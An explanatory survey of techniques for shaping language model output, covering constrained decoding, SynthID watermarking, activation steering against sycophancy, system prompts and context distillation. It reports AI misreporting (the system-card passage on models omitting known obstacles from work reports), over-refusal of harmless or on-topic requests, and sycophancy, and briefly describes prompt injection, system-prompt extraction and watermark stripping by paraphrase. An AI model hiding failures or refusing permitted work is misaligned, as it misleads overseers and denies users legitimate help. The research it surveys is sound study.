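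Kurt, who works at .txt, a company that sells tools for structured output, disputed the result in *Say What You Mean*, pointing out that the prompts were not equivalent. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. With better prompts and an enforced structure, Llama 3 8B improved from 77% to 78% on school mathematics, from 73% to 77% on the letters task and from 41% to 44% on tracking shuffled objects. The letters task had 150 questions, so its gain amounts to about six answers. The reruns are good evidence against a large loss on these tasks, but weak evidence that structure helps. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) agrees that the original study had major flaws, but still concludes that structure can lower performance.

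Lee and colleagues tested separately whether accuracy falls because the prompt asks for a format or because a mask enforces it. Across six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Most structured replies were shorter than the free ones, and wrong answers were most common where the length had changed most. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss. These results suggest that better sampling methods such as ASAp can fix only a small part of the problem.

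Newer closed models mostly lost no accuracy, but GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59 points when XML was enforced, compared with about 3 when it was only requested. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating the answer. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training on structured output had concentrated on JSON. Enforcing JSON can also reduce a large model's accuracy. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constraints generally helped weaker models, but the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, fell from 92.5% to 35.0%.

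The size of the schema also seems to matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no loss in Lee and colleagues' tests, but in Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) its score on hard mathematics fell from 89% to 53% when the prompt asked for JSON. Fan's schema required separate fields for the known values, the approach and a check of every step, and many replies ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loss with the same schema. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition problems, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

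Fan mostly requested JSON without enforcing it, but one test forced GPT-4o-mini to reply by filling in a tool's fields. The model's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% because it wrote no reasoning first. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids this by letting the model reason freely until it writes a trigger token, then switching on the grammar. Models that reason before they answer can work in much the same way, so a hard rule should usually reduce their accuracy only slightly.

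### Rules check form, not meaning

A grammar that requires a verdict of "sound" or "flawed" accepts either one for any proof, so a sycophantic model can follow it and still call every flawed proof sound.

In Chavan's tests, five small models produced valid JSON on all 14 tasks when a grammar constrained their output, compared with 11 to 14 tasks without one. Some models had written prices as text, and forcing them to write numbers gave the correct values. But the grammar did not fix every error. On a task that called for a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, which was valid because the schema required at least one action. A slightly larger model requested both, but wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body of the email.

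Training can improve the values in a model's output as well as its form. In *STAGE* (2026), a grammar improved the structure of a small model's JSON but not the values, while training raised the accuracy of the values by 22 points. Adding the grammar to the trained model lowered that accuracy by two points.

Rules can control meaning when the developer can list every acceptable value. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model writes database queries, and the schema allows only one table name, "orders", so no prompt can make the model name a different table in that field. Code is harder, because a grammar can exclude programs that would have worked or allow ones that don't. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that when the constraint matched the target, it helped a small model more than a large one.

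Open-ended conversation has no fixed list of valid outputs. A developer can ban words, but the same word might appear with a capital letter or a leading space, or the model might spell it out in smaller tokens. Banning all of these forms still leaves synonyms. Suppose users ask a model to check a flawed proof, and it starts its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Correct" 20% and "No" 20%. Banning "Yes" raises the other two to 50% each, so half the users still get a flattering answer. If the developer also bans "Correct", the model can write "This works".

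Banning a phrase also creates the distortion described above. If the banned phrase is "well done", the program steps in only after the model has written "well", and then forces a continuation to which the model may have given a very low probability. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the general problem, which is that the program keeps the opening words even when most of their likely continuations are forbidden, and so amplifies text that the model would rarely write.

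### Watermarking

A watermark is also a rule on token choice, but its purpose is to make text recognisable later, which can help companies comply with laws that require them to mark AI text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented example, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

At each step, the program combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a random-looking seed, which it uses to assign every token a value of 0 or 1. It then draws tokens from the model's usual distribution and pairs them off. The token with the higher value in each pair wins, with ties broken at random. The winners meet in further rounds, each with new values, until one token remains. A three-round tournament starts with eight draws. The experiments generally used 30 rounds, which would take about a billion draws,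 so the program can instead calculate each token's probability of winning directly.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write "mistake" or "error", and the tournament has one round. If "mistake" has a value of 1 and "error" has 0, "mistake" wins unless both draws are "error", so its probability rises to 0.75. If the values are reversed, it falls to 0.25. The two cases are equally common across seeds, so on average each word keeps its original probability of 0.5.

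Anyone with the key can test a text by recomputing the values and averaging them, without running the model. Ordinary text averages about 0.5. In the example, the two draws differ half the time, and the higher of two random values averages 0.75, so the watermarked text averages 0.625. Over 400 choices, chance typically moves the average by only about 0.025, so the watermark is easy to detect. Over 25 choices, chance typically moves it by about 0.1, almost as much as the watermark does, so the watermark is hard to detect.

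Predictable text is harder to watermark. If the model gives "mistake" a probability of 0.95, the chosen word's average watermark score is only 0.524, compared with 0.5 without a watermark, because the candidates drawn are nearly always the same word. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback can increase that certainty. Post-training can therefore weaken a watermark.

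To test whether the watermark affected quality, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million responses with and without the watermark. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Only a minority of users click these buttons, but in a controlled test, raters who compared answers by a smaller model, Gemma 7B, to 3,000 questions also found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark increased the time per token by 0.57% and made different replies to the same prompt somewhat less varied. Google put the system into Gemini, and Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (October 2024) reported that other developers could use it too.

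Rewriting the text weakens the watermark. Each seed depends on the four preceding tokens, so replacing one token disturbs the values at up to five positions, its own and the next four. Replacing every fifth token would therefore disturb the values throughout the text, and asking another language model to paraphrase it can have a similar effect. Dathathri and colleagues also warn that attackers may be able to forge a watermark to make human writing look like AI text. The rule works only if whoever runs the model applies it, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

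## The case for editing the model's internal activations

Activation steering acts on the model's activations, earlier than scorers and hard rules, which act on tokens. Many traits seem to correspond to directions in activation space, which is why steering vectors can strengthen or weaken them. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) cites a well-known example in which Claude 3 Sonnet began talking about the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified an internal feature that responded to mentions of it.

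Steering needs no retraining and takes up no room in the prompt. It is as easy to adjust for each request as a scorer, and adding a vector takes far less computation than scoring ten candidates per token. Users also find it harder to override than an instruction. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) steered models to mention a chosen concept, then rewrote the users' requests to suppress it, and found that steering withstood this better than prompting.

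These directions seem to form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from partly pretrained versions of an open model, Apertus-8B, and used them to steer the finished assistant. Early vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly worked, but those for "evil" had almost no effect if taken before 13 trillion tokens of training. Post-training therefore appears to keep at least some of the directions from pretraining.

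### Making and applying a steering vector

The usual recipe compares activations on text that shows a trait with activations on text that doesn't. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), the researchers took 100 questions in which a user states a wrong belief, each with one answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. They ran the model on both answers, averaged the activations at layer 20 over each answer's tokens, and took the average difference:

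vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

As with DExperts, whatever the two sides share largely cancels out. To steer the model, a program changes the activations at the chosen layer as the model runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

A negative strength reduces the trait. In the earlier example with two activations, the first set the logit of "Yes" and the second set the logit of "No". Suppose the activations average 3 and 1 on sycophantic answers and 1 and 2 on truthful ones, so the vector is the difference, 2 and −1. The flawed proof produces activations of 2 and 1. At a strength of −1 they become 0 and 2, which makes "No" the most likely answer. But the same edit affects the reply to the user with the sound proof, changing the activations from 3 and 0 to 1 and 1, which makes "No" as likely as "Yes".

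| Strength | "Yes" to the flawed proof | "Yes" to the sound proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 91% |
| −0.5 | 33% | 74% |
| −1 | 11% | 42% |

Researchers choose the layer and strength by trial and error. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, tried five layers and four strengths on 72 examples and kept the combination with the least sycophancy. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, they chose layer 24 of 32. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found that layer 8 worked best in the same model and that layer 24 had almost no effect. The two studies made their vectors differently and tested different kinds of agreement, so the right layer for "sycophancy" seems to depend on how the researcher defines it.

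Steering too strongly damages the text. In Buchan's tests, over 88% of replies were valid at strengths up to 2, but fewer than 68% were valid at a strength of 4. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used only strengths at which at most 10% of replies were neither sycophantic nor the opposite, because a rise in such replies meant that steering was damaging the output.

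### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their pipeline starts from a plain-language description of a trait, so nobody has to collect matching answers by hand. The model answers the same kinds of questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

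Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested steering on 53 traits. In Qwen3-8B, steering clearly strengthened 28 traits, 24 were already strong without it, and one barely changed. In gpt-oss-20b, steering clearly strengthened 18, and 29 were already strong. That model refused to write any "evil" examples, so there were none to average into a steering vector, although a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model still worked. Sycophancy was among the traits that steering increased most. However, the researchers only tried to strengthen traits, and a developer would usually want to weaken sycophancy.

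Vectors made for another purpose can also reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took ready-made vectors for playing a Skeptic, a Judge and a Devil's Advocate, and tested them on philosophical questions where the user had stated an opinion. They measured sycophancy as the gap between the log-probabilities of the agreeing and disagreeing answers. On average, the three vectors achieved 68% of the reduction from a purpose-built sycophancy vector on Gemma 2 27B, and 98% on Qwen 3 32B.

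The effect on answers was smaller than those percentages might suggest. On Gemma, the Skeptic vector lowered the sycophancy rate by 9.6 percentage points, from about 60%. On Qwen, random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy on average, so some of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

Steering vectors can also come from single neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that these vectors steer the model about as well as trained methods do, without needing labelled examples.

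### Preventative steering

Steering can also help keep a model from learning an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Preventative steering adds the trait's vector while the model trains and removes it afterwards. Because the vector supplies the trait, training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it. Suppose fitting the flattering replies in the training data requires a first activation of 3, but the model produces 2. Ordinary training would change the weights to add the missing 1. If the developer adds 1 during training, the weights don't need to change, and the activation returns to 2 when the developer removes the vector.

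Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model invent more answers to other questions. Subtracting a hallucination vector after training returned the rate of invented answers to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering kept that accuracy at 79% and did not harm general knowledge.

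The protection from preventative steering can be incomplete. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data full of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. At the highest preventative strength, sycophancy was still 28% in Llama 3.1 8B, 60% in Qwen2.5 7B and 76% in Qwen2.5 14B. Tang and colleagues steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain part of the difference in results. The method also changed how often the models refused harmful requests, though their general knowledge held steady.

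Steering and training can overlap. GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by writing a program that directly edited the smaller model's weights. Zhi Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit was equivalent to steering the model away from repeating itself, with a strength that depended on the current activations.

### Steering only a few tokens

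Most steering methods add the vector at every token, which keeps disturbing the model after it has started to behave as intended. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested prefix steering, which adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next few.

One experiment on OLMo 3 7B measured control by how well the model refused harmful requests and capability by its MMLU-Pro score. Each length of intervention used the steering strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the original capability. Steering only a short prefix kept most of the control of full steering and more of the capability. Steering for longer added a little control but reduced capability further. In one example, steering just the last prompt token made the model begin its reply with "Sorry" and continue refusing without further steering.

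An early edit to the activations can have a lasting effect because once the reply opens with "Sorry", the rest has to follow on from it. The model also keeps drawing on the edited activations through attention, the part of the network that combines information from earlier tokens. The experiments don't show which of these matters more.

Editing activations is also mathematically linked to prompting through attention. An attention head takes a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. Suppose the last token of a request has a weight of 1 and a value of 4, and an added instruction token would have a weight of 3 and a value of 0. Changing the last token's weight to 4 and its value to 1 has the same effect on the average as adding the instruction. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, a steering vector can make this kind of change. The proof covers a single layer with everything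 else held fixed, and the match tends to get worse with longer prompts or more steered tokens.

In further tests on three other models and four more tasks, short prefixes often gave a better balance than full steering, although full steering sometimes gave more control. Two of the tasks required a particular format for the final answer, which came after the reasoning, so the effect can outlast the opening words. When the model had to write a plain answer instead of its usual boxed one, steering gave more control than prompting.

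Bao and colleagues had gone further in May by steering only the prompt. They trained the vector and its strength together, instead of averaging activations, and applied the vector to the first two and last two prompt tokens. These vectors scored higher than vectors applied to every token on AxBench, a test of working a concept into replies, though ordinary prompting still scored highest on one of three models. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics while the model was steered towards an unrelated concept. The vectors were applied to the same four tokens on Qwen and to a similarly small number on the Gemma models.

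| Model | No steering | Every token | Prompt tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0% | 10.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0% | 8.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.0% | 6.6% | 78.2% |

Full steering nearly destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic. Prompt-only steering did much less damage, but the largest model still lost 19 points, which is serious. The mathematics prompts were also long, at around 1,000 tokens. On the two smaller models, the four-token intervention steered less effectively than the full one.

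### Steering against sycophancy

In July 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported some of the largest reductions in sycophancy. They gave five models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer endorsed by an invented expert, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it chose the expert's answer. They tested each model with six prompt arrangements, for 30 configurations in total. To build a vector, they found the five tokens that most influenced each sycophantic reply, blanked them out, and averaged the resulting changes in activations.

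Steering lowered the sycophancy rate in all 30 configurations. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with one arrangement, the rate fell from 76.5% to 24.3%, and the largest fall was from 96.1% to 25.1%.

But a model that ignored the question would score about the same. Suppose it always answered "A". "A" is correct for about a quarter of questions, and for the rest the expert recommends "A" one time in three, so the sycophancy rate would be 0.75 × 1/3, or 25%. Random guessing gives the same figure. Nguyen and colleagues do not report accuracy after steering, and they chose the layer and strength only for low sycophancy, which would favour a setting that broke the model. The printed formula also adds the influence of the sycophancy-causing tokens, although one would expect that influence to be subtracted. The study shows that steering stopped the models from following the expert, but not that they returned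 to the right answer.

In September, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) reported a negative result in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then pushed back, for example with "Are you sure?". The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations just before the second answer that would predict these switches.

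Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen case of giving in scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. An early attempt on Qwen scored 0.81, but it used the same 52 conversations to find the direction and to test it. Each activation had 1,536 numbers, so almost any labelling of 52 examples would have produced a direction that seemed to work. Their validation protocol has four requirements:

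- **New questions.** The direction must work on questions that played no part in finding it. Holding out single conversations is not enough, because several conversations share each question.
- **Shuffled labels.** The score must clearly beat the scores from the same procedure when the labels are random.
- **A known signal.** The procedure must be able to find a direction that certainly exists. The researchers used the difference between prompts with and without pushback, which it detected perfectly.
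- **A bar set in advance.** The direction must score at least 0.70.

The best directions scored 0.58 in Qwen, which barely beat shuffled labels, and 0.55 in Llama, which did not. The researchers then stopped, as planned, without trying to steer the models.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The September models were much smaller, and giving in to pushback is different from following an expert's claim. A vector can also reduce agreement without predicting when the model will be sycophantic, as subtracting from the logit of "Yes" did in the first example. Still, the July study would have been more convincing with held-out questions and a comparison with random vectors.

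Buchan tested whether steering reduces agreement in general. He asked Llama 3 8B Instruct about both sides of each topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs and whether dogs are better than cats. Steering cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, almost all of them matters of taste. It also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The vector was fairly selective, but it had the same fault as the one in the proof example. Kelkar and colleagues found no such harm from the Skeptic and Judge vectors on Qwen, though they checked only 16 factual claims, half of them true.

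One remedy is to steer only when necessary. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each request's activations with those of requests known to need correction. If the match is weak, it adds little or no steering. Otherwise it combines several vectors to suit the request. Using this method against sycophancy would require activations that distinguish a flawed proof from a sound one before the model answers.

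### Transfer, measurement and access

A setting that works for one prompt may do little for another. With the same layer and strength, Nguyen and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Llama 3 8B Instruct by 71 points with one arrangement of the prompt and by 16 with another. The right sign for a vector can also differ between models. Kelkar and colleagues found that a Contrarian vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma when they added it and in Qwen when they subtracted it.

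Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions the idea that each direction has one meaning. He trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked alone but produced an unrelated behaviour when added together. Increasing a vector's strength may therefore produce a different behaviour instead of more of the same one, so developers have to test the exact strength and combination they plan to use.

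Those tests should include written answers. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to use steering to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models. They found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's writing, since a steered model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a good explanation.

Steering requires access to the model's activations while it runs, so a company that rents a closed model would usually have to rely on the provider to apply the steering vector.

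## The case for instructions in the prompt

A company that rents a closed model usually can't edit its activations or weights, but it can give the model instructions. An instruction takes minutes to write and needs no training data, and anyone can read it. If it works badly, deleting it restores the old behaviour on the next request. Instructions can change more than tone. In some experiments, for example, they made chatbots more persuasive.

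Developers who could retrain a model also use prompts to fix faults they find late. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model hits an obstacle, such as a missing file, and leaves it out of its report on the work. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But they were more likely to omit obstacles they knew about, according to the system card's summary, which Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) goes through point by point. Owen's *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (2026) relays a headline that Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, and notes that the headline leaves out what Astra is being compared with.

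OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that new instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A prompt suits this kind of fault because the model already has the information that the file is missing and only has to report it. But the instructions are part of Codex, so a company that builds another coding tool on the same model would have to write its own instructions. Some omissions also remain, and the user can't tell which reports are incomplete. Anthropic's first fix for Claude Fable 5's replies about suicide was also a new system prompt.

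### Why a model obeys its system prompt

The program that runs a chatbot joins the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents into one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where each part begins. The system prompt gets its authority from post-training, which includes many examples of a model following the system prompt. Nothing in the calculation of the logits itself gives the system prompt more authority than a web page.

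*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, explicitly ranks the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and text from tools, such as search results, last. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In the first, the instructions are compatible. For instance, a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish is split into instructions at different levels, and the model learns to follow them all. In the second, a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and the model learns to reply as if it had never seen the lower-ranked message.

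Suppose the system prompt tells the model to point out every error, and the user with the flawed proof writes, "Just tell me it's right." In training, the target reply would still identify the faulty line. After many such examples, the system prompt lowers the logit of "Yes" even when the user asks for that answer.

This training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract its system prompt by 63%. The model also resisted jailbreaks better, although the training data had not covered them. However, it refused some harmless requests. A newer project, IH-Challenge, also trains models to prioritise trusted instructions. OpenAI says it improves resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page.

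The priority is still only a learned tendency, not a hard rule. A system prompt shifts the logits by an amount that depends on everything else in the sequence, so a persuasive user message or a cleverly written web page can shift them back.

### How much a pretrained model already has

A stronger version of the case for prompting rests on the claim that post-training mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining. If this is true, a good prompt might produce much of the same behaviour.

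*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which says that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. People judged its replies to be as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time.

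LIMA still changed the weights, which Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They took replies from Llama 2's chat version and checked how the pretrained version ranked each token. It ranked about 78% of the tokens first and about 92% in its top three. Many of the exceptions were stylistic, such as greetings and disclaimers. The researchers then wrote a prompt called URIAL, which consists of a short instruction and three fixed examples of questions with good answers. With this prompt, the pretrained Mistral 7B did better on their tests than the version Mistral had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

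The token counts are weaker evidence than they look. In a 100-token reply to the flawed proof, the two models might differ only on the first token, but that token could be "Yes" for one and "No" for the other. Once the text starts with "No", the pretrained model will predict much of the rest, so the models could match on 99% of tokens and still give opposite verdicts.

In a later paper, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also found that URIAL fell short of fine-tuning on established tests, and that adding more examples to the prompt didn't fully close the gap.

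*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) compares putting four examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on 48 datasets. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested four pretrained models on 11 datasets from types of task not included in the fine-tuning. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the correct answer, averaged over several wordings of each task.

| Model | No help | Four examples in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning |
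|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.051 | 0.192 | 0.479 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.434 | 0.660 | 0.634 |

Fine-tuning did better on three of the four models. The exception, Qwen3 8B, was by far the strongest to begin with, and the best version of fine-tuning still scored 0.673 on it. The tasks mostly had short answers from a fixed list, so they don't test the conversational style that URIAL aimed at. Still, the results suggest that a prompt can replace fine-tuning only when pretraining has already taught the model to follow instructions fairly well. Sparse steering during decoding showed much the same difference between Qwen and Llama models.

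Other evidence fits the hypothesis better. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each mathematics problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on the first attempt, but their pretrained versions solved more when given many attempts. In those experiments, training had mostly made the model more likely to write solutions that it could already write occasionally. This is consistent with the formula for the ideal trained model, which multiplies each reply's original probability. But the result offers little support for relying on prompts, because users want the right answer on the first attempt, and no one has shown that an instruction can make correct solutions as likely as training does.

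### Training a prompt into the weights

If a prompt works well, a developer can train the model to behave as if the prompt were always there. Anthropic researchers introduced this method, context distillation, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt contained example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The training objective was to minimise

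loss = KL(old model with the prompt, new model without it)

Suppose the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are 0.67 and 0.24 without the prompt, and the prompt swaps them. The loss starts at 0.42 nats. A training step raises the logit of "No" and lowers the logit of "Yes", each in proportion to the gap of 0.42 between its probabilities with and without the prompt, and does not change the logit of "Maybe". When the loss reaches zero, the model gives the same probabilities without the prompt as with it.

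In a simpler version, developers collect replies that the model wrote with the prompt in its context, delete the prompt and fine-tune the model on the rest. OpenAI did this with its safety policy in the first stage of deliberative alignment.

Distillation saves the tokens that the prompt would have used, but it gives up the main conveniences of prompting, because nobody can read or delete the instruction in the weights, and changing it takes another training run. Distillation also does not improve on the prompt, so in the example, 24 users in 100 would still get "Yes".

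### Turning up the system prompt

Post-training can also work against a prompt. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model instructed to answer as a six-year-old would. When asked for the melting point of iron, the model answers 1,538 degrees Celsius, because its habit of being a knowledgeable assistant is stronger than the instruction.

Their remedy is to amplify whatever the system prompt changes. At each token, the program runs the model twice, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant." It then combines the two sets of logits:

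new logit = prompted logit + α × (prompted logit − default logit)

An α of 0 gives ordinary prompting. Suppose the default prompt gives "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" logits of 2, 1 and 0, and a request for strict criticism changes them to 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The differences are −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The probability of "No" is then 45% at an α of 0, 67% at 1 and 82% at 2.

This is the DExperts formula with one model in both roles, so it needs no extra training. The developer can also replace the default prompt with one that describes the unwanted behaviour, such as being too helpful. There is little to amplify if the request for criticism barely changes the logits for a sound proof, but if it makes the model slightly too harsh on sound proofs, the method amplifies the harshness too.

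Dong and colleagues tested five open models. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. In the off-topic tests, the system prompt restricted the model to one subject, such as medicine. In the last two rows, it gave the model the role of a student who was good or bad at mathematics.

| Test | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met strict instructions on format and length | 71.8% | 80.3% | 76.7% |
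| Refused off-topic questions | 17.9% | 60.6% | 80.7% |
| Refused adversarial off-topic questions | 1.4% | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| Accepted on-topic questions | 98.9% | 72.5% | 43.9% |
| Mathematics accuracy as a good student | 83.5% | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Mathematics accuracy as a weak student | 43.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The method clearly strengthens the system prompt's effect, but it is less selective than Dong and colleagues suggest. Acceptance of on-topic questions fell on all five models in their results, although they write that it stays stable or rises. With α at 2, Llama refused more than half the questions it was supposed to answer. A prompt that asks for some refusals seems to make refusing more likely in general, and the method amplifies that whole effect. The model also got worse at mathematics when playing the good student, so part of its low score as the weak student may come from damage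 to the model rather than from playing the role better.

The other four models gained less on format and length. They improved by 1 to 3 points at an α of 1, and all four did worse than with ordinary prompting at an α of 2. The method also roughly doubles the computation for each token and requires access to the logits, so most customers of closed models, who have the most reason to rely on prompts, can't use it.

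### The same instruction in other words

Two prompts that mean the same thing can produce quite different results. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested several ways of training on varied wordings to try to fix this. The simplest worked best overall. It uses many wordings of each task but only one wording in each batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update. On Llama 3.2 1B, this method raised the score for the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363.

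Mixing all the wordings of an example in one batch worked less well, because the updates for different wordings had opposite signs for 57% to 64% of the weights. Two more elaborate methods add a term to the loss. PPCL penalises a model for giving different probabilities under different wordings, and CoIN pushes the model's activations for equivalent prompts closer together. Both mostly did no better than simple batches, because their gains in training largely failed to carry over to new tasks.

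Every method left a large gap between the best and worst wording, at 40% to 57% of performance. On Llama 3.1 8B, several methods even lowered the score for the worst wording.

Training a model on a single task can make it less sensitive to how that task is worded. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, used one fixed instruction to train models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi then reworded the instruction and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the models' scores across wordings. Fine-tuning reduced sensitivity by about 54% to 71% in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was much less sensitive before fine-tuning, which made no clear difference to it, although the choice of training instruction affected its final sensitivity.

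Some apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. On a product search task, fine-tuning seemed to make Qwen3 8B more sensitive when it wrote its answers freely. The increase disappeared when Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two allowed answers, even though over 99.8% of the written answers were valid.

All these models have under 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording. But a developer who tests only one wording can't tell whether a bad result comes from the model or the prompt. The best wording can also change with the model. In *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advises developers to revisit their task prompts and their AGENTS.md files, which hold standing instructions for coding agents, to keep unnecessary text out of the model's context.

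### Long conversations and repeated costs

An instruction shares the model's attention with all the text that comes after it. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 500-token system prompt would get half of it in a 1,000-token conversation and 1% in a 50,000-token one. Real models don't spread attention evenly, and training teaches them to keep attending to the system prompt, but its influence can still fade as the conversation grows. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li et al., 2024) found that Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably from their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation.

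Those models are old, but current agents work for much longer. When a Codex session fills the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, the earlier work is usually replaced with a summary, a process called compaction. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why a fix failed. An instruction the user gave hours earlier could be lost in the same way. GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes that carry over between context windows. A developer can also repeat an important instruction later in the conversation, though this uses more tokens.

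The system prompt costs money on every call. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, or $0.40 per million for cached text, which the provider has already processed in an earlier request (Willison, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, 2026). A 5,000-token system prompt over a million calls would cost $40,000 at the full price and $2,000 if every call used the cache. With the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, cached text cost $1 per million tokens, so the same fully cached prompt would have cost $5,000. At the current prices, a company with a few thousand calls a day has little financial reason to train a stable prompt into the weights. Caching helps less when the instructions differ for each user, because the provider can reuse its work only up to the first token that changes.

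## The case for disclosure labels and warnings

A disclosure label gives people information about a model's replies without changing them, whereas prompts and the other methods described so far are meant to change what the model writes.

Advocates argue that people have a right to know when a machine made what they are reading or watching, since they often can't tell by themselves. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people struggle to recognise AI-made images, audio and video. A label can inform people and leave them free to decide what to do with the content. For example, an adult who enjoys an encouraging chatbot can keep using it after a label discloses its bias.

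Labels also require no access to the model. A company that rents a closed model can add a banner to its own chat window. A social network can label posts written by models it has never run, if it can recognise those posts, for example by a watermark.

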